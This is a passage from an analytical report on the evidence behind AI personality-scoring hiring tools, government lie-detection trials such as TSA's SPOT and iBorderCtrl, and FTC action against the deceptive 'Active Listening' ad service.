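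Humantic AI's staff noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The auditors declined in order to stay independent, giving up possible access to the data and the model. They had no reason to think the company changed its software in response, but couldn't rule it out. Both companies may have changed their products since 2021.

### Why instability counts against a score

Two scores that disagree can't both be good measures of the same trait. Suppose that a score from a résumé correlates with the real trait at *v₁*, a score from a LinkedIn profile correlates with it at *v₂*, and the two scores have nothing in common except the trait. Then

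correlation between the two scores = *v₁* × *v₂*.

Crystal's two scores for dominance correlated at 0.23. If they were equally accurate, each would correlate with real dominance at about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. The same calculation gives 0.28 for Humantic AI's extraversion scores with and without a LinkedIn address. If the scores share some errors, for instance because the same job titles skew both, the real figures are lower.

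One of Crystal's scores could be better than that, but only if the other were worse. If the résumé score correlated with real dominance at 0.8, the LinkedIn score would correlate with it at only 0.29. An employer who ranked some applicants by résumé and others by LinkedIn profile, as both products allow, would then be mixing a good measure with a bad one without knowing which was which.

Passing a stability audit proves much less than failing one, because a score can be stable, as shoe size is, without measuring personality. Humantic AI's scores from Twitter accounts didn't change at all over seven to nine months, but the software may simply not have looked at any new tweets. The auditors had no independent measure of the students' personalities, though they didn't need one to show that other scores were unstable.

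### Interviews in German

One of the auditors, the journalist Hilke Schellmann, also tested two interview products for MIT Technology Review in 2021. She and a colleague advertised a fake job for an office administrator and researcher and chose the traits they wanted, and then Schellmann applied.

Curious Thing interviewed her by phone and gave her 8.5 out of 9 for competence in English. She took the interview again, answered every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, and got 6 out of 9 for English. She answered in German again in a third interview and got the same score. Rhea and colleagues mention that the candidate also got high English scores for answers in Chinese.

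She read the same German text to myInterview, which scores the Big Five from video interviews. The software transcribed her German as if it were English, and the transcript began "So humidity is desk a beat-up." It produced a personality profile and rated her a 73% match for the job, in the top half of everyone the journalists had asked to apply.

Han Xu, a co-founder of Curious Thing, replied that nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result "extremely valuable". But an English test should be able to detect when someone isn't speaking English. Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with myInterview, said that the algorithm had inferred the tester's personality from her voice rather than her words. Fred Oswald, an industrial psychologist at Rice University, objected that intonation isn't a reliable sign of personality. Donnelly's explanation is also hard to reconcile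 with myInterview's marketing, which *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) quotes as promising fairness "by concentrating only on what a candidate is saying".

A test with one candidate can show that a product returns a confident score even when the transcript is nonsense. It doesn't measure how often the product goes wrong, and real applicants are unlikely to answer by reciting Wikipedia in German. But a strong accent or a bad phone line could also make parts of a transcript nonsense, and the recruiter would still see an ordinary-looking score.

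### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

The Bavarian public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, tested Retorio's video interview software in early 2021. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* describes the results. The software rated an actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. When the journalists darkened a video of a Black woman, her agreeableness scores fell and her neuroticism scores rose. The software rated an Asian man much more conscientious and much less neurotic in front of a bookshelf than in front of a plain wall. Changes to the sound made little difference.

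The darkened video is the best of these tests because the journalists could change the brightness without changing the woman's words or movements. The outfit test is less well controlled because the actress had to perform again and may have spoken or moved a little differently.

Retorio replied that these factors counted "just like in a normal job interview". Human interviewers may think better of someone with books, and a model trained on people's impressions would learn to score that person higher. But Retorio can't use this defence and also claim that the score describes the applicant's own personality. At most, the score describes a trait that people perceive in her, and she can improve it by sitting in front of a bookshelf.

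Retorio has also advertised profiles that show how well people fit a job "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity". According to Drage and Mackereth, the company says it compares the average scores of different groups in its training data and adjusts them if it finds significant differences. This could equalize the groups' average scores, but it wouldn't protect an individual whose camera makes her face look dark.

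Christoph Hohenberger, Retorio's managing director, told MIT Technology Review that he didn't know the details of the broadcaster's method, and that Retorio was an "assisting tool" rather than an automatic filter. Mark Gray, who had introduced it at Airtame, used it that way, alongside a screening call, a skills test and a live interview. He thought the bigger question was whether people judge character any better. Neither answer explains why a bookshelf should affect a candidate's score, though considering other evidence about the candidate can reduce the harm.

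### The Cambridge demonstration

Students at the University of Cambridge built a program, the Personality Machine, that lets anyone try a similar experiment. It gives Big Five scores for a picture of a face, and the scores can change radically with expression, clothing, lighting or background. Euan Ong, one of the students, told the university that such models often link personality to unrelated properties of an image, such as its brightness.

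Ong called the program "a toy version" of what the team believed companies were using. The program shows that a model built this way can be unstable, but not that Retorio's or myInterview's model is. The broadcaster's test is better evidence about Retorio because it used the actual product.

The students worked with Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth of Cambridge's Centre for Gender Studies, who go further and argue that some uses of AI in hiring are little better than an "automated pseudoscience", comparable to physiognomy and phrenology. For their paper, Drage and Mackereth searched the websites and white papers of HireVue, Retorio and myInterview for "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender", and analysed what the companies promised, but didn't test any software.

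Hansson's definition of pseudoscience requires a doctrine, and marketing is the right place to look for one, although it is weak evidence about whether software works. Drage and Mackereth found Retorio claiming to analyse "speech, gestures and micro-expressions" to produce insights into personality. They also quote its claim that its tools are "globally applicable" because it trained them on more than 100,000 people from around the world. A large and varied set of faces doesn't establish that the same movement reveals the same trait in all of them. The charge of pseudoscience is fair here, though less fair to a product that only scores what applicants say about their work.

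Drage and Mackereth also dispute that a vendor can make hiring fair by removing race and gender from the data. In their view, employers' ideas of a good personality already depend on both, so software that looks for an "ideal candidate" helps to create one. Applicants learn to perform for the software, and those who can afford coaching do it best. Drage conceded that the companies might not be acting in bad faith.

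Researchers are trying to make these tests more systematic. Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2025) propose using generative networks to create versions of an applicant with a different apparent gender, ethnicity or age, and comparing the personality scores. This requires no access to the scoring model. It will be hard to change only one thing, though. If the generator also lightens the picture or adds a slight smile when it makes a man look like a woman, the auditor can't be sure what changed the score.

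### HireVue and the face

HireVue, based in Utah, records applicants answering a fixed set of questions and sells employers software to assess the recordings. In 2019 it said it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview, and that its assessments could reveal applicants' "cognitive ability", "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence". The company said facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score, and language made up the rest.

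In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. EPIC's main charges in *In re HireVue* were deception and unfairness. It said HireVue was deceptive because it denied using facial recognition but analysed facial expressions, which the Commission's own definition of the term covers. (HireVue may have meant only that its software didn't identify people.) EPIC said HireVue was also unfair because it used secret and unproven algorithms on applicants who couldn't see their scores, challenge them or opt out.

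HireVue stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in early 2020, but announced this only in January 2021. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, said nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% to a model's predictive power, and 4% in jobs with a lot of customer contact (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*). Kevin Parker, the chief executive, said such a small gain wasn't worth the concern about bias. These are the company's own figures, but it had little reason to understate the value of a feature it had been selling.

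The 0.25% is consistent with the earlier 10% to 30%, because a component can make up much of a score and add almost nothing to its accuracy. One reason, Zuloaga said in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, is that people's facial movements usually match what they say, so analyzing them adds little information. But a vendor might not notice even a worthless component. Suppose that facial movements unrelated to job performance had a 20% weight in a score, and that the facial part varied as much as the verbal part but independently of it. Removing the facial part would raise the score's correlation with performance by only about 3%, say from 0.30 to 0.31. Yet for two applicants whose answers were about equally good, it would determine who ranked higher.

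HireVue and EPIC explained the decision differently. HireVue (2021) said it had acted "proactively" after advances in language processing left visual analysis with no significant value. EPIC (2021) pointed out that the move followed its complaint. Parker told SHRM both that the visual parts contributed less than before and that public concern had grown.

On the same day, HireVue published the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, the firm of Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. On fairness and bias, the auditors found that the company's assessments "work as advertised". The audit covered one use, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The auditors advised HireVue to check for bias against different accents. Minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, such as "I don't know", which the software struggled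 to score and passed to human reviewers.

As Rhea and colleagues observe, audits of hiring software mostly look for discrimination, because American guidelines on employee selection concentrate on it. Software that scored applicants at random would treat every group alike and could pass such an audit. HireVue's "works as advertised" result is therefore little evidence that its scores identify good workers. HireVue also hired the auditors itself, whereas Rhea and colleagues worked without the vendors.

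HireVue kept its analysis of speech. In early 2021, Zuloaga said that pauses and tone of voice were small factors in the models, and that the company was reviewing them for bias. Parker said that the software mainly transcribed the answers and assessed their content, not the speaker's accent or diction. He also said that employers generally saw candidates in groups, ranked by likelihood of success, rather than with individual scores. Only about 20% of customers used automated scoring, and the others had people watch the videos. By 2022, Drage and Mackereth were describing the product as AI-powered keyword analysis.

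Zuloaga denied that HireVue had ever judged who people were by watching them talk, and said that this "would be a horrible model". Scoring the content of answers is easier to defend, especially if the questions concern the job. But Parker said that HireVue had thousands of models, each customised for a role at a particular company and not interchangeable, so a customer would learn little from even a good audit of another customer's model.

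## Government trials of lie and intent detection

Unlike a laboratory or a hiring auditor, a government can test these methods on real travellers or benefit claimants, who have something to lose, with the real base rate of wrongdoing and the staff who will do the job. But an agency usually investigates only the people its method flags, so it learns how many of them had done something wrong but not how many guilty people it let through. To estimate that, it also has to investigate some people chosen at random.

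### Behaviour officers at American airports

The largest of these programmes relied on people rather than software. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security checks at American airports, began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), based partly on the methods of Israel's airline, El Al. Officers learned to recognise 94 indicators, including signs of stress, fear and deception. Working in pairs, they watched each passenger for less than 30 seconds and added up points for the signs they saw. A passenger with enough points got a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. If the score then passed a second threshold, or the officers found something like a forged passport, they called the police. The method was roughly that of a classifier, which records cues, weights them and compares the total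 with a cut-off.

TSA spent about $900 million on SPOT between the 2007 and 2012 fiscal years, and by the end had about 3,000 officers working on it at 176 airports. These figures come from *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. TSA expanded the programme before anyone had tested whether the signs worked. A pilot in New England had tested only whether airports could run it. Officials later told GAO that they had expanded it because of threats such as suicide bombers, and had relied on the research available at the time.

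GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) counted what happened between May 2004 and August 2008:

| Stage | People |
| --- | --- |
| Boarded at SPOT airports | About 2 billion |
| Sent for extra screening | 151,943 |
| Referred to the police | 14,104 |
| Arrested | 1,083 |

Police arrested 427 of these people for being in the country illegally, 209 on outstanding warrants and 166 for carrying forged documents. TSA identified no direct link to terrorism or threat to aviation in any of the arrests. It also didn't know whether choosing passengers at random would have led to just as many arrests.

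### The validation study

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, hired a contractor to compare SPOT with random selection. At 43 airports, officers screened 23,265 passengers picked for their behaviour and 71,589 supposedly picked at random. The study, published in 2011, concluded that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, depending on whether "high-risk" meant having forged documents, carrying a serious prohibited or illegal item, or being arrested.

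The study was right to compare the behaviour group with a random group, but the 2013 audit found that it had handled the two differently. Officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. At one airport they chose "random" passengers by calling out a number, such as seven, and stopping the seventh person. Officers also screened 61% of the random group in three busy summer months, compared with 33% of the behaviour group, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of traveller.

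The arrest figures were also skewed because passengers picked for their behaviour were much more likely to be referred to the police than those chosen at random. Suppose a passenger needs 6 points for extra screening and 10 for a call to the police (both numbers are invented). Someone picked for behaviour starts the screening with at least 6 points and needs at most 4 more, while a randomly chosen passenger starts with few or none. Everyone arrested from the random group had forged documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, but police arrested most of those from the behaviour group for other reasons, such as old warrants or public drunkenness.

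SPOT may still have beaten chance at finding forged passports, since people who carry them have reason to be nervous. But finding forged passports isn't the same as finding terrorists, as Keller-McNulty and colleagues had objected in 2008. Between 2004 and 2008, officers sent about one passenger in 13,000 for extra screening. Even if they chose 52 times better than chance, the most favourable figure, they would have stopped only about 52 in every 13,000 high-risk passengers, or 0.4%.

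This affects how to read GAO's best-known finding from 2010, that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports on at least 23 occasions. One of them flew out of Newark in August 2008 on his way to terrorist training in Pakistan. With a 0.4% chance of stopping a plotter on any one trip, officers would have had about a 9% chance of stopping anyone on all 23. The trips are therefore weak evidence about how well officers judged the passengers they watched, but they do illustrate how little a programme that stops one person in 13,000 can catch. (A plotter on his way to a training camp may also have had nothing to hide in his luggage and little reason to be afraid.)

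Officers may also have been profiling passengers rather than responding to their behaviour. GAO describes a small study of a similar programme in another country, in which passengers picked for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers picked at random, but no more likely than passengers with similar physical attributes. The researchers attributed the first result to profiling. TSA investigators concluded that a manager at Newark had directed officers to profile passengers to a limited extent, and TSA fired the manager. Of 25 randomly selected officers whom GAO interviewed at four airports, 20 said they had never seen profiling and five said it was going on.

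The signs themselves did poorly, although this evidence is harder to interpret. The contractor tested 41 of them on past referrals and reported that 14 were associated with at least one high-risk outcome. GAO's larger analysis found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out to be low-risk. Some of those 20 results may be artefacts of how passengers were selected. Everyone in the data had already scored enough points for a referral, so passengers who showed a sign that did predict risk needed fewer of the others. A meaningless sign would then be more common among the low-risk passengers in the data. The data also had other faults, and GAO considered it too unreliable to show whether the signs worked.

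Officers didn't apply the signs consistently either. Over two years, their referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 officers took part in no referrals. The rates varied more with the airport where an officer worked than with anything else GAO measured. Some of the variation between airports may reflect real differences between passengers, but 21 of the 25 officers interviewed said colleagues could interpret certain signs differently.

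DHS rejected GAO's advice to limit funding. It said it had research supporting behaviour detection that it had not published for security reasons, and that removing one layer of security might weaken the others. It also said that SPOT looked for fear and stress rather than lies or terrorists. That claim is more modest and easier to defend, but TSA wrote in its own strategic plan that behaviour detection "must be dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm".

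TSA later reduced the funding and shortened its list to 36 signs, citing 178 sources for them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) checked all the sources and found that 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three offered valid evidence for the signs TSA had cited them for, and together they covered eight signs. GAO also found that TSA by then had data on the effectiveness of its baggage screening and explosives-sniffing dogs, but still had none for behaviour detection.

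### Voice analysis of British benefit claimants

In 2007 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions began paying councils to test software from the Israeli company Nemesysco that looked for signs of risk in the voices of people claiming housing and council tax benefit. Councils used the results to decide which claims needed further checks. The department called the first results positive and offered £1.5 million for another 15 projects, according to ITPro's *Lie detectors to combat benefit fraud*. A larger trial ran from late 2008 through 2009, according to a study by Adams, Oldfield and colleagues of how staff and claimants experienced it.

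The later results were worse. In *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011), DWP said it "could not conclude that VRA [voice risk analysis] worked effectively and consistently" and had decided not to use it.

The early optimism is easy to explain even if the software didn't work. Operators also received training in questioning and in judging behaviour, so a council that caught more fraud couldn't tell whether the software had helped. In a bulletin for councils, the department presented one call as a success for the method. Staff had put a claimant on hold and heard him say, "Quick, quick it's the Housing", and ask someone what he should say, which is suspicious without any voice analysis. Luck would also have helped, because the last round involved 24 councils, and about one council in 20 would pass the usual statistical test for beating chance even if the software did nothing.

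A better trial would have given every operator the same training and script, then shown half of them random risk scores instead of the software's. Still, the department tested the method before deciding whether to adopt it nationally, spent about £2 million, and stopped when the evidence didn't support it. TSA adopted its method nationally before testing it, at several hundred times the cost.

Private companies were also customers. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, noted that banks and insurers had used voice analysis as well.

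### iBorderCtrl

Between 2016 and 2019, the European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a project to build a lie detector for travellers, along with other border checks. It cost €4.5 million, according to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*. Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament for Germany's Pirate Party, sued for the project's documents, so his page is an opponent's account.

Before their journey, travellers would use a webcam at home to answer questions from a computer-animated figure, as Popular Science's *Here’s how an AI lie detector can tell when you’re fibbing* describes. Software would estimate from their faces how likely they were to be lying. At the border, a guard would see a risk assessment that combined this estimate with checks on identity and documents, and would make the final decision.

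The deception module used Silent Talker, the Manchester program described earlier. *Borderline decisions?* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024) reports that Silent Talker's developers got 74.6% accuracy in a 2018 study of 30 people, and 63% to 70% in a 2006 study of 39. These figures differ slightly from MIT Technology Review's, given earlier. Most participants were European men, although the system was meant for travellers from outside the EU.

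The 74.6% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 30 people. If each person counts as one trial, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be from 59% to 90%. Filming more answers from the same people would help only a little, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Even if 74.6% were right, nearly all the travellers the system flagged at an ordinary border would be honest, as in the imaginary checkpoint.

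Minkin and Brandner also criticise the theory behind the module. Its developers assume that liars show stress, mental effort, attempts to control themselves or "duping delight", the pleasure of fooling somebody. Other psychologists think micro-expressions may only be signs of suppressed emotion, which honest travellers can have too. No one has shown that the software is accurate at borders. If someone had shown it to be accurate enough, these objections wouldn't matter, an argument Minkin and Brandner concede could be made. As it is, a sound theory would be the main reason to expect results from 30 volunteers to hold for a family arriving from Nigeria.

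They are less convincing when they say that software should replace or assist guards only if it is more accurate than human experts. They cite a study in which trained parole officers were right 76.7% of the time, slightly better than Silent Talker. But GAO cites a meta-analysis that found no difference between trained and untrained people, so border guards may do much worse than those parole officers. A less accurate tool can also help an expert if the two make different mistakes, though nobody has shown that Silent Talker and border guards do.

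Minkin and Brandner report that the project never released the results of its pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Those results might not have answered these questions anyway. According to Breyer, the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted, in reply to his parliamentary questions, that the project hadn't evaluated how many people the software classed as potential liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups. If so, the pilots, like TSA's in New England, could show that the equipment ran at a border but not that it detected lies.

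### The court case over the documents

Breyer sued the EU's Research Executive Agency in March 2019 for documents on the project's ethics, legality and results. The European Commission had said that independent experts had confirmed the project's scientific assumptions, but the EU refused to release their assessment. In court, the agency said that a project's methods don't have to be scientifically recognised to qualify for EU funding. That rule is reasonable because research has to include untested ideas, but it means that the funding isn't evidence that the method works.

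At a hearing in February 2021, the agency's lawyer argued that disclosure would harm the companies' commercial interests and reputations, and that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary". The presiding judge said the documents discussed people's ethnic characteristics, and asked whether publishing them might calm the debate. This account comes from a press release by Breyer's office, reprinted in Statewatch's *EU* (2021).

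In December 2021, the EU's General Court ruled partly for each side. It let the public see passages on the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general, including the risk that automated lie detectors accuse innocent people. The agency could withhold what the project's staff had written about iBorderCtrl itself, including its false positives, its legality, the risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce that risk.

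After the judgment, Breyer received many heavily redacted documents. He appealed, arguing that the public interest outweighed private profit and applied from the start of the research. Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret in lie detector biometrics* reports that the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023. Breyer still claimed a partial victory because, in his reading, the judges protected only the "tools and technologies" that a project develops and didn't treat all its results as trade secrets. The withheld material still includes the technical design, the legal and ethical assessments, the data collection process and the progress reports.

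The courts decided only who could read the documents, but the outcome makes it very hard for anyone outside the project to find out whether the software worked. The companies benefit most from that secrecy if the error rate is high. The project also had aims beyond academic research. The Commission said it didn't envisage deploying a working system, but Breyer quotes a redacted communications plan in which the consortium said "a statutory legal basis will be required" and proposed approaching lawmakers to encourage one.

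### The Pentagon's Polygraph Next

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for security clearances, wants $30.3 million over five years for a new kind of polygraph, called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that the agency asked for $6.42 million for 2027 and about $6 million for each of the next four years. Congress had not approved the request by late September 2026. The money would pay for sensors that take readings without touching the person and for software that scores the results. The Pentagon would use the system to vet staff and look for "insider threats". It already uses ordinary polygraphs more often than before to find out who leaks to the press, and had tested about 50 Joint Staff officers by September.

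Work on prototypes began in 2023, when the Pentagon chose two companies. Presage Technologies says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, while Altec Research tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. Four universities would evaluate the prototypes against health care standards, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and its rules for accrediting equipment, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DIU Developing Enhanced Credibility Assessment Tool*. Health care standards can help establish whether a camera measures a pulse correctly, but not whether the person is lying.

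Experts told MIT Technology Review that AI would add uncertainty to an already weak test. Suppose a person's pulse correlates with lying at 0.3, and a camera's reading correlates with the actual pulse at 0.8. If the camera's errors are random, its reading correlates with lying at only 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. Better software can reduce the camera's errors, but it can't raise the correlation with lying above 0.3 using pulse alone. Combining several signals might do better if they don't all rise for the same innocent reason, such as fear of losing one's job.

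In July 2026, the Pentagon was still preparing AI tools to judge trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). On September 30, after Defense News asked about experts' criticisms, DCSA said that its current research did not include facial action coding, micro-expression analysis, vocal analysis, large language models or other generative AI, but that it would keep monitoring those technologies in case they became useful.

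If that is accurate, the programme has left out voice stress and micro-expressions, which have some of the worst results in laboratory tests. But DCSA didn't address the other AI models in its slides, which were supposed to find "deceptive speech" patterns in spoken and written language. The statement also doesn't rule out remote sensors and automated scoring, the two main items in the budget request.

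The Pentagon's separate trials of eye-tracking have continued partly because Congress added $3 million for them in 2023. DCSA told Biometric Update that it was evaluating commercial systems "in response to a congressional requirement". Researchers at the University of Maryland and Texas A&M later tested EyeDetect in the field, but the 2026 budget lists no new money for the work. The government's rules for granting security clearances don't currently authorise officials to use eye-movement scores as evidence.

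### Deterrence and confessions

Agencies can have reasons to keep such programmes even if they catch no one. TSA told GAO in 2010 that SPOT was partly meant to deter terrorists, and that deterrence was hard to prove. It measured arrests and confiscated items instead. But successful deterrence could make arrests fall, and TSA said that passengers often carry prohibited items by mistake.

Deterrence depends on what people believe. Suppose a smuggler gains *G* if he gets through and loses *L* if he is caught, and he thinks his chance of being caught is *p*. If he weighs up the average result, he stays at home when

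*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If someone stands to lose nine times as much by being caught as he stands to gain, believing the risk is just over 10% is enough to stop him. The lie detector's accuracy matters only if it affects what he believes, so even the foil-covered box that Keller-McNulty and colleagues joked about could deter people.

The deterrent effect may not last, though, because smuggling gangs and terrorist groups can send someone through as a test and tell others what happened. A nervous first-timer can't test the device this way, so a fake one probably works best on amateurs. It will also flag innocent people. If staff act on those flags, they will search people or turn them away for no reason, and if staff ignore the flags, others will eventually notice. Random searches also deter people, and they don't depend on anyone believing that a machine can detect lies or intent.

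Honest people can be deterred too. Someone who drops a benefit claim after hearing about a lie detector may have been cheating, or may have had a valid claim but feared the test. The council saves the same amount either way. To count these savings as fraud prevention, the council would have to investigate a sample of the dropped claims.

A lie detector doesn't have to work to elicit confessions. Psychologists have used fake ones to get franker answers since 1971, when Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced the "bogus pipeline". A confession can be valuable if it leads to something investigators can check, such as a hidden bank account. To find out whether the real device adds anything, an agency could test half of its subjects with it and half with an identical one that records nothing, then compare how many confessions investigators could confirm in each group.

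DHS's argument about layers of security is different, because an extra layer that detects nothing can add only deterrence. Remote sensing may also need to be accurate, depending on whether people know about it. A sensor they know about could frighten them into honesty even if it didn't work, but a hidden one can't deter anyone or prompt a confession, so it can be useful only if its readings are accurate.

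## Enforcement cases and the line between overselling and fraud

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions dropped voice analysis because its trials hadn't shown that the technology worked. But a seller can sincerely believe in a useless product or lie about a useful one, so whether the seller has broken the law depends on what it claimed, what evidence it had at the time and, for fraud, what it knew.

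### From honest error to fraud

The table lists five situations and what an accuser would have to show in each. It follows American law because most of the cases in this section are American. The rows on unsubstantiated and false claims describe Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules, and the row on fraud describes an ordinary lawsuit by a customer.

| Situation | Evidence | Seller's knowledge | Reliance and loss |
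| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest error | The seller had good evidence, but later evidence contradicts the claim | The seller believed the claim | The customer may have lost money, but nobody cheated her |
| Vague boasting | Nobody could test the boast | Irrelevant | The law assumes that sensible customers don't rely on it |
| Unsubstantiated claim | The seller had no reasonable basis when it made the claim | Irrelevant, so sincere belief is no defence | The claim would matter to customers, but none of them has to prove a loss |
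| False claim | The claim is untrue | Irrelevant | The claim would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, but none has to prove a loss |
| Fraud | The claim is untrue | The seller knew this, or didn't care whether the claim was true, and wanted the customer to act on it | The customer had good reason to rely on the claim and lost money by doing so |

A claim can start as an honest error and later become grounds for alleging fraud. Suppose a vendor tests its conscientiousness score properly on 2,000 applicants and advertises a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, but a larger study then finds only 0.05. The original figure was an honest error. If the vendor leaves it on its website after the new study, it is making a false claim, and if its managers have read that study, a customer could start to argue fraud.

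Lawyers call vague boasting *puffery*. The ANA (2024), an American advertisers' association, defines it as obvious exaggeration and other claims that nobody can measure. It adds that the same words can be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another. For example, "Our AI understands people" is probably puffery above a photograph of a smiling team, but beside "emotional stability: 61" it starts to look like a claim that the software measures emotional stability.

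Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC tests for a false claim by asking whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead. The test doesn't depend on the seller's intentions, so the FTC can stop a false advert without finding out who knew it was false.

### The reasonable-basis rule

The FTC can also act against a claim that nobody has shown to be false. In a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer, it warned that an advertiser breaks the law by making a claim without a reasonable basis, "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true", according to the law review article *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*. Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement on evidence for advertising, an advertiser who makes an objective claim implies that it has grounds for it, and customers would trust the claim less if they knew the advertiser had none. An advertiser without grounds therefore misleads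 customers about its evidence even if the product works.

An advertiser that cites evidence must have at least the evidence it cites, so a vendor that says "studies show" needs the studies. If the advert doesn't mention evidence, the FTC decides how much is reasonable by considering the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts would expect. These factors ought to set a high standard for hiring software, because a false score can lose someone a job and, as Rhea and colleagues' audit showed, a basic check is cheap.

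Later evidence doesn't cancel the violation. Suppose a company advertises in January that its software detects dishonesty in a speaker's voice, without having tested it, and a university shows in December that the software works. The company still broke the rule in January, although the FTC would probably not sue. The FTC can also use later evidence to interpret tests the company already had, or to write a narrower order.

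Some critics think the FTC is too strict with advertisers. *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warns against burdening honest advertising that gives customers useful information. A small firm that has a good product but can't afford trials might be unable to say that the product works. But the firm can still give buyers useful information by describing what its software records and disclosing that it hasn't tested the score.

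The rule suits products that claim to read personality, emotion or intent, because the FTC only has to ask what evidence the vendor had and doesn't have to establish what an applicant is really like. Seppälä and Hirvonen's evidence-based definition of pseudotechnology also puts the burden of proof on the vendor.

### Active Listening

Cox Media Group (CMG) owns local television and radio stations across the United States and sells advertising to small and medium-sized businesses in those areas, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*. In 2023 it began offering them a service called Active Listening. MindSift, a New Hampshire company, supplied the service and worked with 1010 Digital Works, a one-owner Wisconsin company. The service supposedly used AI to identify people who were about to buy something, based on conversations picked up by their phones,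 televisions and smart speakers. Gizmodo's *FTC Fines Marketers Nearly $1 Million* quotes one of CMG's examples of a useful remark: "The AC is on it's last leg!"

CMG Media Corporation claimed its product could detect an intention to buy from people's speech. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, quotes the company's website as promising adverts that would make people think "wow, they must be a mind reader". CMG also wrote on the site, "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." Customers could buy exclusive territories with a radius of 10 or 20 miles.

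When some customers were sceptical, MindSift ghost-wrote answers for CMG to give them, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*. In one answer, MindSift wrote that "voice related behaviors" made up 40% to 50% of the behaviour the system took in. CMG's staff also spoke of 570 data sources, and named Alexa, Google, OpenTable and Samsung. As proof, they pointed out that almost every app asks for microphone access, which is not evidence that CMG received any recordings. The ghost-written answer also offered customers a way to check the list by uploading it, after which Facebook or Google would "match those users", but a match would show only that an email address belonged to an account.

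The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data. CMG's customers received lists of email addresses, which the companies had bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup. The addresses came from all over the country. For example, a business that had paid to reach people within ten miles of Orlando got a list in which only a fraction of the people lived nearby.

The companies had also told customers that consumers had "opted in" to being listened to by accepting the terms of service on their apps and devices. The FTC charged that this was false too, because nobody had sought such consent. In its May 2026 press release announcing the settlements, the FTC added that clicking through compulsory terms doesn't count as opting in to something so invasive, and that a working version of Active Listening would have broken the law without proper consent. That position isn't in the complaint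 or order against CMG, and no court tested it because the companies settled.

CMG agreed to pay $880,000 and its two partners $25,000 each to compensate CMG's customers. The FTC issued the final orders by a 2–0 vote on August 26, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026). For 20 years, the companies may not misrepresent their advertising services, their use of voice data, people's consent or their ability to target an area. They must also keep any tests or other evidence that cast doubt on their claims. Each violation could cost them up to $53,088.

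The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, had asked the FTC for stronger measures, including the deletion of data and a ban on surveillance products. It objected that the orders seemed to allow secret listening as long as the seller advertised it accurately. The FTC (2026) rejected that reading in its reply and said it had fitted the orders to the deception it alleged because the case involved no actual surveillance.

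The FTC charged the companies with deception rather than fraud, and they neither admitted nor denied it. But under one clause of the FTC's order against CMG, the alleged facts are enough to satisfy a section of the bankruptcy code that, as PPC Land explains, covers debts obtained by false pretences, false representation or actual fraud. CMG therefore couldn't escape the payment by going bankrupt, and couldn't contest the alleged facts in bankruptcy court. The clause applies only to collecting the money, and the FTC didn't have to prove what anyone at CMG knew. It is hard to see how a company that bought and resold email lists could believe they came from live conversations, though CMG may have relied on what MindSift told it.

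The FTC brought a second charge against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, for giving CMG the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive its customers. *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (2026), by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, contrasts this with the case of Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. The FTC acted against Rytr but later reversed itself. The firm infers that a supplier is probably safe if it sells a tool that somebody else could misuse, but not if it writes the deceptive claims itself. On that reading, a company that licenses an emotion-recognition model to resellers would be at more risk if it also wrote their brochures.

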